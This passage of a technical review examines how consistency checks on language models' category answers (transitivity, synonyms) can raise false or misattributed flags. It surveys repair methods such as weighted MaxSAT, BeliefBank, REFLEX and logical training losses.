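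*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) supports this. The study located individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that were tied to particular entities, and found the same neuron when the prompt contained a misspelling, an acronym or the name in another language. Suppressing the neuron made the model unable to recall facts about that entity. The effect varied between models, so it may not hold for those in RedirectQA. Even if it does, a model could recognise an entity under both names but retrieve the right fact under only one.

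GPTKB v1.5 already contains much of the material for a larger test. It stores alternative names as separate entities, and Ghosh and colleagues found 112,000 subjects linked to 124,000 other names by relations such as "also known as". They treat these extra names as a flaw that inflates the number of entities by at least 2%. But because the crawl handled each name separately, a checker could compare the classes that GPT-4.1 gave under the two names and ask the model about the differences. GPTKB 2.0 is less suitable because it merges the names during construction and gathers later facts for the merged entity, so the finished knowledge base doesn't show how the model would have answered under each name.

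## Why sound answers get flagged

Although both rules are valid, a flag proves that the model has made a mistake only if every statement uses its words in the same sense, "A is a B" always means "every A is a B", and the recorded answers are the ones the model normally gives. When one of these conditions fails, the check can produce a false positive, which is a flag on statements that don't conflict in their intended sense or one that comes only from noise in the answers. In other cases, the check produces a misattributed flag, where the conflict is real but the flag marks the wrong statement.

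### Words that change their sense

Funk and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 listed water as a kind of drink and river as a kind of water. Transitivity then implies that a river is a drink, so if a model sensibly answers that it isn't, the check flags a contradiction. But "water" means a liquid in one premise and a body of water in the other, so the three answers are compatible. Hand-made hierarchies have the same problem. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (2024) describes how "foil" fell under both concrete objects and abstract entities because the entry covered a material used in ornaments and an artistic motif.

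The remedy is to specify the intended sense with a description. Funk and colleagues found that overly short names did more damage to early versions of their hierarchies than most other errors, so they added context to their questions: a description of every concept, the topic of the whole hierarchy, and the superconcept under which the program first found the concept. If a candidate still failed verification, the program used the candidate's description to get a clearer name from GPT-3.5. A checker should also use the same description of "water" in both premises and the conclusion. A premise that is true only under a different description is about a different concept and doesn't belong in the chain.

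The drop in GPTKB 2.0's judged accuracy without descriptions came with a rise in every other rating that Hu and colleagues used:

| Judge's rating | With the subject's description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Plausible | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Implausible | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| False | 0.5% | 7.7% |

The description was hidden only from the judge, after the knowledge base was complete, so the facts did not change. Yet the share of facts rated false rose about fifteenfold. The effect on a checker is probably smaller for medical classes, since "skeletal muscle fibre" is less ambiguous than the name of a person or a film.

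### Instances, roles and parts

English uses "is a" for several relations. In *Evidence of Large-Scale Conceptual Disarray in Multi-Level Taxonomies in Wikidata*, Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues compare "the Earth is a planet" (an instance) with "a terrestrial planet is a planet" (a subclass). Only some combinations of these two relations yield a conclusion. The Cecil in the table was a lion in Zimbabwe.

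| First link | Second link | Example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass | Subclass | Lions are mammals, and mammals are animals, so lions are animals | Yes |
| Instance | Subclass | Cecil is a lion, and lions are animals, so Cecil is an animal | Yes |
| Instance | Instance | Cecil is a lion, and the lion is a species, so Cecil is a species | No |
| Subclass | Instance | Male lions are lions, and the lion is a species, so male lions are a species | No |

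A checker that records every link as "subclass of" will flag a model for denying that Cecil is a species.

People often confuse "instance of" with "subclass of". Brasileiro, Almeida and colleagues, in *Applying a Multi-Level Modeling Theory to Assess Taxonomic Hierarchies in Wikidata*, examined Wikidata as of January 2016. One set of links implied that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, was a profession. He was listed as an instance of computer scientist, and computer scientist was indirectly a subclass of profession, when it should only have been an instance of profession. Of 17,819 classes that were also instances of other classes, 85% were involved in a case where one item was both an instance and a subclass of another.

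Dadalto and colleagues later found about 2.04 million such pairs in data from September 2020. Genes and proteins accounted for 85% of them, largely because contributors and automated programs had imported whole databases without settling whether the entries were classes or individuals. The total therefore partly reflects a few bad imports. Better evidence of human confusion comes from *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021), in which Shenoy and colleagues looked at statements that editors had removed. In nearly half a million cases, the editors had replaced "instance of" with "subclass of" or the reverse. For example, they changed "laboratory centrifuge" from an instance of laboratory equipment to a subclass of it. WikidataCon's *A Call to Improve the Wikidata Ontology* (2025) still lists confusion between subclass and instance among the unresolved issues.

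Some researchers deliberately ignore the distinction between instances and subclasses when testing language models. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues merged Wikidata's instance and subclass links into one relation for their hierarchy of medical specialists, arguing that the difference is arbitrary in a graph where an instance can have instances of its own. This may do little harm in a hierarchy of medical specialists, but in a hierarchy of animals it would imply that Cecil, an individual animal, is a species.

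Treating a part or a role as a subclass causes similar flags. GPT-3.5 listed knees as a subcategory of legs, though a knee is part of a leg. If it also answers that legs are limbs, the check will flag it for answering that a knee is not a limb. The check would also flag a model for answering that a rat is a laboratory animal and that laboratory animals live in laboratories, but that rats do not live in laboratories. These answers are compatible because the first means only that some rats are laboratory animals.

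Funk and colleagues used verification questions to catch such mistakes. The question about instances worked very well, and the one about parts worked somewhat less well. For roles, a checker can ask whether something could be an A without being a B. A rat can live its whole life outside a laboratory, so "rat" is not a subclass of "laboratory animal".

### General claims that allow exceptions

Subclass transitivity requires "a chair is a kind of furniture" to mean that every chair is furniture, but people who say this may mean only that chairs typically are. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, showed that people accept that A is a kind of B and that B is a kind of C, yet still reject that A is a kind of C.

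In the first experiment, 20 students rated whether 80 objects belonged to one of five categories: chair, bed, lamp, shelf or case. They then rated whether the same objects, and the five categories themselves, were furniture. Half of the students accepted that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. The second experiment used 22 students and eight general categories, including sports, tools and pets. Of the 15 students who counted clocks as furniture, 14 accepted that Big Ben is a clock but denied that it is furniture.

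| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the student accepted the second premise (chairs are furniture) | 1,279 | 2,401 |
| Cases in which the student also accepted the first (a car seat is a chair) | 848 | 1,398 |
| Conclusions rejected after both premises were accepted | 287 | 509 |
| Rejections as a share of the first row, as Hampton reports them | 22% | 21% |
| Violation rate (share of the second row) | 34% | 36% |

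The last row applies the definition of the violation rate for language models to Hampton's counts. Hampton chose the objects to produce the effect, aiming for about 25% of cases, so these rates don't measure how often people break transitivity in general. But the effect is real and not just carelessness, because the students rejected the conclusion for the same objects fairly consistently, and in the second experiment they didn't change their minds when they rated the second premise again at the end.

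One explanation is that the middle word changed sense, so that a car headlight is a "lamp" in a different sense from a table lamp. Hampton tested this on the 44 objects for which between 25% and 75% of responses broke transitivity. If ambiguity were the cause, people who kept to one sense should have excluded the object from both the middle category and the general one. There were 230 such responses, but another 232 included the object in both. Since most objects drew mainly one kind of response or the other, Hampton concluded that ambiguity could explain at most about half of the objects.

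Hampton's explanation is that people judge categories by similarity. A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and people sit on it, while a chair resembles other furniture because it has legs and stands in homes. Because these features differ, people can count a car seat as a chair and a chair as furniture without counting a car seat as furniture. A language model that learned from human writing could well judge categories the same way.

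The obvious remedy is to ask the model "Is every chair a piece of furniture?" Uceda-Sosa and colleagues included a question of this form, but they also asked "Is a surgeon a medical specialist?" and treated the two wordings as equivalent, which is reasonable for surgeons but not for chairs. Hampton expected most people to answer no to the "every" question after considering the counterexamples, though the experiments didn't test this. A checker could therefore also ask the model to name a chair that isn't furniture, and drop the premise if the model gives a good example.

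Some statements have no clear answer even when worded with "every". In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 students about 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two sessions. The students agreed with each other about clear cases, such as that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. They disagreed about intermediate cases, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. A model that changes its answer about bookends is therefore doing no worse than people.

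A checker could use a graded question to keep such cases out of the premises. *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024) uses HyperLex, a set of 2,616 word pairs that people rated from 0 to 6 for how far one thing is a type of another. ConfirmValue can't replace this rating, because a score near the threshold could mean either that the model lacks information about what bookends are or that it has this information and classifies them as borderline furniture.

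### Should a checker impose transitivity anyway?

In one transitivity violation that Funk and colleagues noticed, GPT-3.5 accepted that hospitals are healthcare facilities and that healthcare facilities are commercial buildings, but not that hospitals are commercial buildings. They suggest that the second premise may be wrong, or that it may be reasonable from an American perspective even though hospitals aren't primarily commercial. They imposed transitivity anyway because a concept hierarchy depends on it.

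This is a good reason if the aim is to build a hierarchy. People use a hierarchy to look up everything under a concept, which only works if each class contains the members of its subclasses. But GPT-3.5 was not necessarily wrong to reject the conclusion. The question was whether one concept was "typically understood as a subcategory" of another, and that wording could encourage the reading that Hampton found in people. The lack of transitivity may come partly from the wording.

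In another of their examples, GPT-3.5 classified coffee as a hot beverage and iced coffee as a kind of coffee. The imposed transitivity rule then makes iced coffee a hot beverage, which is false. Funk and colleagues report that missing links seemed rare and that cycles never appeared, but they don't count how many false links the rule added. A checker can instead query the model again with "every" in the premises. If the model then answers that not every coffee is a hot beverage, the rule no longer implies that iced coffee is one, and the checker raises no flag.

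### Near-synonyms

People can use two names interchangeably in everyday speech even if the names don't cover exactly the same things. GPT-3.5 treated chai tea as a synonym of spiced tea, but Funk and colleagues point out that in many countries chai is just the word for tea. Suppose a model answers that people use the two names interchangeably and that spiced tea is a spiced drink, but that not every chai is a spiced drink. All three answers make sense if the first describes common usage in some countries.

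The kind of flag this is depends on how the synonym question was worded. If the question was whether people use the names interchangeably, the flag is a false positive, because the checker treated a loose synonym as an exact one. If the question specified an exact synonym, as in Evontree, the model was wrong to answer yes for chai and spiced tea, and the flag is misattributed.

Even the stricter question isn't enough, since the judges rated about one in eight of Evontree's confirmed synonym triples as wrong. A checker could also ask whether there is any chai that isn't spiced tea, and whether there is any spiced tea that isn't chai. If only the first answer is yes, spiced tea is a subclass of chai, and the checker should store it that way. These questions are especially useful before merging names into clusters, where one loose synonym can affect many others.

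### Errors in the reference ontology

A check that takes its premises or expected answers from a reference ontology can flag a correct answer if the ontology is wrong. For example, Wikidata classed "chemical element" as a subclass of "concrete object". A lump of mercury is a concrete object, but mercury the element is a class of such lumps, and "chemical element" is a class of those classes. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* recommends deleting the subclass link. Until an editor deletes it, a test based on that link will penalise a model for saying that elements aren't concrete objects.

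Errors of this sort are common. In *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes*, Patel-Schneider and Doğan (2024) counted first-order classes, whose instances are individuals, and second-order classes, whose instances are first-order classes. No class with members can be both. Yet Wikidata's links made roughly 2.4 million classes second-order, and about 98% of these were also first-order. Even "human" did not qualify as a first-order class, partly because Wikidata listed several people as instances of themselves.

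The simplest protection is to ask the model about each premise. If it rejects the bad link, the chain no longer has two accepted premises, so the checker can't flag it. A checker that can't ask about each premise should look for links that many flags share, as *Conceptual Diagnostics* did with Wikidata's music genres.

Patel-Schneider and Doğan used a similar idea to shorten their list of conflicts. One of their searches for classes with conflicting orders returned about 84 million pairs of items. They removed every pair whose conflict would disappear if an editor fixed another pair nearer the source, which left about 3.8 million. They warn that many results are only strong evidence of an error, and that finding the right correction usually takes further analysis. A checker of language models could group its flags the same way, so that one bad link isn't counted as hundreds of separate mistakes.

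### How much noise can explain

A model can also be flagged when its knowledge is perfect and the questions are clear. Suppose it knows every fact in a hierarchy but has an independent 5% chance of answering each question wrongly. On 10,000 valid chains, it will accept both premises about 9,025 times and then deny about 451 of those conclusions, a violation rate of 5%. Taking the majority of three independent answers to each question would reduce the error rate to 0.7%, and the majority of five would reduce it to 0.1%.

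Repetition only helps with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Evontree computes ConfirmValue from the model's probabilities, so the same question always gets essentially the same score. What varies is the wording. Because Tu and colleagues require a pass on all four wordings, a small miss rate per wording adds up:

$$\text{share unconfirmed} = 1 - (1 - m)^4$$

Here m is the chance that the model fails on a given wording of a conclusion it knows, and the formula assumes that failures are independent. The table compares this rule with a more lenient one that requires three passes out of four.

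| Miss rate per wording | Unconfirmed if all four must pass | Unconfirmed if three must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 4.3% | 16.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 5.2% |

The second row matches Evontree's gap rate. The strict rule suits premises because it excludes statements that the model affirms in only some wordings. Applied to conclusions, it raises more flags, since each extra wording is another chance to fail. A checker could require four passes for a premise but flag a conclusion only if it fails on at least two wordings.

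However, the scores suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. If the model missed each wording independently 4.3% of the time, more than nine in ten gaps would have failed on just one wording. Assuming the published figure is a plain average over the wordings, a gap with three scores of 0.50, the average for conclusions that passed, would need a fourth of about −0.86 to match the gaps' average of 0.16. That would be a much firmer "False" than the model's typical "True". More likely, many gaps scored low on several wordings, which suggests that the model was unsure of them or rejected them.

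Any checker could save the scores for each wording, which would show whether noise or awkward phrasing explains the gaps. That is the likely cause if most gaps fail on only one wording, but probably not if they fail on three or four.

### When the model was right to withhold assent

Under these rules, a conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. GPT-3.5 once classed fungi as non-flowering plants, for example. If it also labeled "mushrooms are fungi" true and "mushrooms are non-flowering plants" false, the check would flag the "false" label. The three answers do contradict each other, but that label is correct and the mistake is in the statement about fungi.

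This seems to have happened often in Evontree. The two judge models rated 74.6% of the 1,396 gap conclusions correct and the other 355 or so false. If the judges were right, the model was right not to confirm those 355, and each of them rests on at least one false premise. Treating every gap as a fact the model lacks would then be wrong about a quarter of the time, and probably 44% of the time without the triangle filter.

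The published percentages also allow a rough count for all 8,661 derived conclusions:

| | Judged true | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the model | 5,913 | 1,352 |
| Not confirmed (gaps) | 1,041 | 355 |
| Total | 6,954 | 1,707 |

The model failed to confirm 15% of the true conclusions and 21% of the false ones. If these failures were random, the two rates would be about equal, so the model had a weak ability to tell true conclusions from false ones. It still confirmed 1,352 false conclusions. The check flagged none of these, although each depends on at least one false premise.

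#### Why conclusions can be more accurate than premises

The derived conclusions were more accurate (80.3%) than their premises (74.8%) because a chain with a false premise can still end in a true conclusion, as in the penicillin example. If errors in the two premises were independent, both would be correct in only 56% of chains (0.748 × 0.748). For 80.3% of all conclusions to be true, about 55% of the other chains would have to end in a true conclusion.

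The required share is smaller if errors cluster. At the extreme, if the two premises of a chain are always both right or both wrong, 74.8% of chains would have two correct premises, and only 22% of the rest would need to end in a true conclusion. The real figure could also fall outside this range, because some premises appear in many chains and others in none, so the average accuracy of premises within chains may differ from their overall average. In any case, a true conclusion is poor evidence that its premises are true.

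#### How far to trust the judges

Tu and colleagues don't report having human experts check these labels. For the version with the filter, GPT-4o-mini judged 75.3% of the statements correct and DeepSeek-V3 judged 73.8% correct. These similar totals don't show that the two judges agreed about individual statements. Each rejected about a quarter, so in principle they could have rejected entirely different statements.

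A fairly accurate judge can still distort the count. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of true statements and 90% of false ones. If t is the real share of true conclusions, the judge will rate a share 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) as true. Setting this equal to 0.746 gives t of about 0.81. About 269 gap conclusions would then be false instead of 355, because the judge would have mislabelled more true statements as false than false ones as true.

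Judges also need to be told which sense of a name is meant, as the GPTKB 2.0 ablation showed. When given descriptions, the judge model came close to the human graders. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were equally reliable on medical subclasses, because the GPTKB 2.0 judge was checking facts about named entities and could look up evidence on the web.

### Measuring the precision of flags

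The precision of a check is the share of its flags that are correct. The only way to measure it reliably is to have people examine a sample, for instance as follows:

1. Save every flag with its three statements, the descriptions of the concepts, the exact questions, and the model's answer to each wording.
2. Draw a random sample, with separate samples for contradictions and other gaps, and for the transitivity and synonym rules, since one kind of flag may be much less reliable than another.
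3. Add some chains that raised no flag, so that the graders can't assume that every chain contains a mistake.
4. Have two people who know the subject independently grade each statement as true, false or unclear. They should see the descriptions but not the model's answers.
5. Ask the model about all three statements again, using "every", the descriptions and several new wordings.
6. Classify each flag using the table below.

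| Model's answers in step 5 | Graders' verdict | Type of flag |
|---|---|---|
| The conflict disappears | Any | False positive, from noise or from the way the checker read the answers |
| The conflict remains | All three statements true | Correct |
| The conflict remains | Conclusion true, at least one premise false | Correct about the conclusion, but misses the false premise |
| The conflict remains | Conclusion and at least one premise false | Misattributed |
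| The conflict remains | Both premises true, conclusion false | Impossible if the words keep their sense, so grade it again |

The last row helps catch mistakes that the descriptions didn't prevent. If the graders accept that rivers are water and that water is a drink but reject that rivers are drinks, the word "water" has changed its sense between the first two statements.

A checker should report both the share of flags that point to a real conflict and the share that also identify a statement the model is wrong about. Suppose that of 240 sampled flags, 150 are correct about the conclusion, 54 are misattributed and 36 are false positives. Then 85% of the flags point to a real conflict (95% confidence interval about 80% to 89%), but only 62.5% also identify a statement the model is wrong about (56% to 68%). For a list as long as Evontree's 1,396 gaps, a random sample of about 240 is enough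 to estimate a share near 75% to within 5 percentage points. If many flags share a premise, they aren't independent and the sample needs to be larger.

Judge models can still help with the flags that nobody has time to grade. Comparing a judge's ratings with the human grades on the same 240 flags shows how often it mislabels true and false statements. The calculation with t above can then use those error rates to correct the judge's totals for the remaining flags.

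## Finding the faulty statement and correcting the model

Human graders can decide which statement in a flagged chain is wrong, but a checker that raises thousands of flags needs an automatic method. Logic alone can't identify the wrong statement, because contradictions of the same form can have errors in different places. If a model answers that mushrooms are fungi and that fungi are plants, but that mushrooms are not plants, the second premise is wrong. If it answers that skeletal muscle fibres are not cells after affirming both premises that imply they are, the final answer is wrong. The choice therefore has to depend on other evidence, such as the model's confidence in each answer or how well the answer fits with the model's other answers.

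### Minimal conflict sets

A minimal conflict set is a set of statements that can't all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The three answers about mushrooms form such a set. Any two of them are compatible, so a program that only compares statements in pairs will miss the conflict. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that much larger sets can also be inconsistent even when every pair of claims in them is compatible.

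A statement can belong to several minimal conflict sets, which helps to narrow down the suspects. Suppose a model gives these five answers:

1. Skeletal muscle fibres are muscle cells.
2. "Muscle cell" and "myocyte" are synonyms.
3. Myocytes are cells.
4. Muscle cells are cells.
5. Not every skeletal muscle fibre is a cell.

Answers 1, 4 and 5 form a minimal conflict set, and so do answers 1, 2, 3 and 5. A repair has to remove at least one answer from each set. Removing answer 1 or answer 5 resolves both conflicts, but removing only answer 4 leaves the conflict through "myocyte". If the model made only one mistake, it must be in answer 1 or answer 5, but the logic doesn't determine which.

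A simple way to find a minimal conflict set is to start with all the statements and try removing each in turn. If the remaining statements still conflict, the program leaves that statement out. Otherwise, it puts the statement back. This takes one consistency test per statement. An algorithm called QuickXplain needs roughly k log n tests to find a conflict of k statements among n, because it removes them in large blocks. The difference matters a lot when each test is a call to a language model and hardly at all when ordinary software does the testing.

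Language models can be poor at finding conflicting statements in one step. In a study by He and colleagues, several models were given sets of about 30 claims and asked for the largest consistent subset. On claims based on Wikipedia edits, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept, and about a third of those it kept should have been removed. A program that used the same model to test smaller groups of claims, then removed at least one claim from each conflict it found, kept 97% of the claims it should have kept, and fewer than 2% of those it kept should have been removed. On another set of claims, the one-step request did slightly better. The contradictions planted in the Wikipedia set were all between two claims, so those results don't show how well models find conflicts among three.

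A checker can also look for conflicts as the answers come in. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that adds each new answer to a formal record of the earlier ones and uses a solver to test whether all the answers can be true together. If they can't, the solver returns a subset of answers that conflict. The newest answer is always part of the conflict, but the mistake may be in an earlier one.

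### Choosing with weighted MaxSAT

The most common way to choose between suspects is weighted maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT. The solver receives a list of conditions with weights and looks for the truth values that break conditions with the smallest total weight. For the mushroom example, it works like this:

1. Each statement gets a variable that is either true or false: m for "mushrooms are fungi", f for "fungi are plants" and c for "mushrooms are plants".
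2. Each of the model's answers becomes a soft condition, which the solver may break at a cost equal to its weight. If the model holds the premises with strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 and the denial with a strength of 0.8, the conditions are m (0.9), f (0.6) and not-c (0.8).
3. Transitivity becomes a hard condition, which the solver may not break: ¬m ∨ ¬f ∨ c. In words, either a premise is false or the conclusion is true.
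4. The solver searches for the cheapest truth values that satisfy the hard condition.

There are eight ways to assign the truth values, and the hard condition rules out only the model's original answers. Three of the other seven change one answer, and the remaining four have a higher penalty because they change at least one more.

| Answer given up | Cost if the denial has strength 0.8 | Cost if the denial has strength 0.4 |
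|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms are fungi | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fungi are plants | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mushrooms are not plants | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With the denial at 0.8, the solver minimizes the penalty by giving up the claim that fungi are plants, which is the right correction. At 0.4, it gives up the denial instead and wrongly concludes that mushrooms are plants.

More answers can correct this. Suppose the model also denies, with a strength of 0.4 each, that yeasts and moulds are plants, and accepts with a strength of 0.9 that both are fungi. All three contradictions then depend on the claim that fungi are plants. The solver drops that claim because its strength is only 0.6, while keeping it would mean giving up all three denials, which have a combined strength of 1.2. The solver can find a mistake that no single contradiction would have revealed, but only if it handles all the contradictions together.

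The method fails when the model is confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the model assigns a strength of 0.95 to the false statement that fungi are plants, 0.9 to the correct statement that mushrooms are fungi, and 0.8 to the correct statement that mushrooms are not plants. Reversing the last answer resolves the contradiction with the least loss of strength. The answers are then consistent, but the original error remains, and they now also include the false statement that mushrooms are plants.

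#### What the weights should be

The strengths can't simply be any convenient score, because the solver adds them up. Suppose that each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a whole set of truth values is then the product of p for every answer kept and 1 − p for every answer changed. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the cost of changing an answer is

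$$w = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This can change which statement the solver rejects. Suppose a premise with p = 0.95 conflicts with two denials with p = 0.6 each, and the other premises have enough weight to be kept. If the weights are the probabilities, the denials have a total weight of 1.2 and the premise has 0.95, so the solver rejects the premise. With the formula, the denials have a total weight of 0.81 and the premise has 2.94, so the solver keeps the premise.

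The formula only helps if the probabilities are accurate. Evontree's ConfirmValue would be a poor substitute because it can score a near tie at about 0.5, where the formula would give a weight close to zero. The answers also need to be independent. If the same quirk in the wording makes a model answer that mushrooms, yeasts and moulds are not plants, the solver counts one piece of evidence three times.

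### BeliefBank

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, built around Macaw, a question-answering model that is small by current standards. The system stores Macaw's yes/no answers and its confidence in each, and revises the stored answers without changing Macaw itself. People selected the system's rules from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday facts. The rules consist of 1,836 implications, such as that a dog has a tail, and 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories, such as bird and fish.

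BeliefBank measures consistency as one minus the violation rate. A solver looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. Unlike subclass transitivity, BeliefBank's rules have exceptions (some dogs have no tail), so each rule is a soft condition with its own weight. BeliefBank uses a separate set of 1,072 facts about seven entities to balance these weights against Macaw's confidence.

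The system's feedback step also adds three stored answers to the prompt when it asks a new question. For example, Macaw answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The most useful version chose the stored answers that would conflict most strongly with a possible answer to the new question.

The test used 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants. It measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that are accepted.

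| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| With feedback | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |

Using both together raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6%.

Macaw mostly erred by accepting false statements, such as that a poodle is a bathroom. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Mutual exclusivity catches this kind of error. For example, Macaw accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver dropped "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree. Transitivity and synonym propagation alone would have missed this mistake.

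The solver also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. BeliefBank has weak rules that infer categories from properties, such as that something with a tail is a dog, a cat or another animal on a list. Several of these rules supported "cat", and their combined weight led the solver to reverse Macaw's correct answer. The feedback step could also introduce errors by spreading an early mistake to later answers. When the prompt contained the false statement that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw changed its answer to whether a poodle is a dog from yes to no.

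The gain in accuracy may also come partly from how the test was made. Kassner and colleagues labelled only the starting facts for each animal or plant by hand and used the rules to infer the other labels. The answer key is therefore consistent with the rules the solver imposes, so making the model's answers consistent with those rules will tend to bring the answers closer to the key. The gain might be smaller on facts that people had labelled one by one.

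### The parts of everyday things

Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, used the same approach with stricter rules. They asked people to sketch how the parts of 100 objects fit together, and turned the sketches into 11,720 true or false statements, such as that the shell of an egg surrounds the yolk. They tested GPT-3 and a larger version of Macaw. One model accepted both that the shell surrounds the yolk and that the yolk surrounds the shell.

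The rules covered relations that are symmetric ("next to"), asymmetric ("surrounds"), transitive ("inside"), or paired as opposites ("above" and "below"). GPT-3 violated these rules in 43% of the cases where they applied, and Macaw in 19%. For transitivity alone, the rates were 32% and 10%.

The solver treated every rule as a hard condition, so the violation rate necessarily fell to zero. Accuracy also rose, from 53.8% to 70.3% for GPT-3 and from 59.5% to 79.3% for Macaw. Answering "true" every time would have scored 59%, so the raw answers were no better than a crude guess. They still contained enough information for the rules to improve them. As with BeliefBank, these gains may overstate the benefit, because Gu and colleagues used the same four kinds of rule to expand 2,752 sketched relations into the full answer key. After the correction, 20% to 30% of the answers were still wrong, although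 none broke a rule.

### Rules that come from the model

These systems work only on subjects for which somebody has written rules by hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes ConCoRD, which uses a second model to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another and then passes these judgements to a MaxSAT solver. ConCoRD doesn't need hand-written rules or further training, but it takes more computation per question, and the best choice of second model varies between subjects.

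*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduces REFLEX, which gets the rules from the model being tested. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, REFLEX has the model generate reasons why the answer might be true, then reasons for those reasons, and so on. It then asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the reasons imply the conclusion. The resulting networks averaged more than 350 statements per question. A MaxSAT solver then looked for the way to make each network consistent with the lowest total penalty.

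On three sets of science questions, consistency rose from between 86% and 88% to about 96%, but accuracy barely changed:

| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 80.2% | 80.0% |

This contrast with BeliefBank supports the suspicion that BeliefBank's gains came partly from its answer key, since the answers to these questions didn't come from REFLEX's rules. But the model was also more consistent to begin with, and some of its rules were wrong, which could also explain the contrast.

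A confident error can cause the solver to change a correct answer. In one case, the model correctly labeled as false the statement that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but it gave high confidence to the false statements that deltas are a kind of water reservoir and that water reservoirs could always provide fresh water. Together, these two statements imply that deltas could always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the one correct answer. In a sample of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, Kassner and colleagues attributed about 30% of the failures to false beliefs that the solver did not correct. REFLEX ran on an 11-billion-parameter model from 2022, and there seems to be no published repeat on a 2026 model.

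### Steering with an external reasoner

Finding the faulty statement is much easier if some of the statements come from a trusted source. In *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (2024), Monti, Kutz and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against an ontology written in description logic, a family of formal languages in which software can reliably test consistency. A program translates the answer into this language, adds it to the ontology and runs the reasoning software. If the result is inconsistent, the software returns a minimal conflict set, which the program turns into a new prompt that points out the problem. Suppose the ontology states that mushrooms are fungi and that no fungus is a plant. If the model answers that the mushroom in a particular basket is a plant, the answer must be wrong, because the ontology's statements are trusted. Monti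 and colleagues didn't test the proposal, but *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (2025) describes a working version built on HermiT, a widely used reasoning program.

The new prompts will pass on any mistakes in the ontology, and they won't correct a false answer that doesn't contradict it. Their wording also matters a great deal. *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 180 questions about small ontologies. GPT-5.4 answered only 43.9% correctly at first, mostly because it answered "unknown" when the ontology implied "no", often through disjoint classes. It then had up to three more attempts, with one of three kinds of feedback:

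| Feedback after a wrong answer | Correct after three rounds |
|---|---|
| A plain message that the answer was wrong | 81.7% |
| The reasoner's verdict | 97.8% |
| The verdict and a reminder that a missing statement isn't a denial | About 67% |

The reminder is logically correct, since it restates the open-world assumption, but it made the feedback less effective than a plain request to try again. It probably encouraged the caution that had caused the mistakes. The high scores for the other prompts don't show that GPT-5.4 had learned to reason better, because once "unknown" is ruled out, a model can reach "no" partly by elimination. These scores also depend on software that already has the right answer, which a checker without a trusted ontology doesn't have.

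### Training with logical losses

All of these systems leave the language model unchanged, so it can make the same mistake the next time someone asks. Training on the rules could change the model itself. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines a penalty based on the probability that a model's answers satisfy a rule, if each answer is drawn independently. For transitivity, only one combination of answers breaks the rule, so the penalty is

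$$L = -\ln\bigl(1 - p_1\,p_2\,(1 - p_3)\bigr)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model accepts the premises and p₃ the probability that it accepts the conclusion. In the mushroom example, these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The probability of a contradiction is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.432, and the penalty is about 0.57.

Training lowers this penalty by weakening all three answers at once. If the model computes each probability from its own score with the standard logistic function, the push on each score is proportional to one minus the strength of the answer. In the example, the pushes are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.2, with the largest on the claim that fungi are plants. MaxSAT rejected the same answer, and this method has the same weakness. If the claim that fungi are plants had a strength of 0.95, it would get the smallest push and the correct denial would get the largest.

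*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) applies this kind of training to language models, using BeliefBank's rules. Unlike a solver with hard conditions, the training doesn't guarantee consistency. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), predictors trained with the same penalty satisfied the rules of sudoku in 23% to 42% of cases. Sudoku has many interlocking rules, so this result is weak evidence of how well the penalty would work for subclass statements.

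### Evontree's fine-tuning

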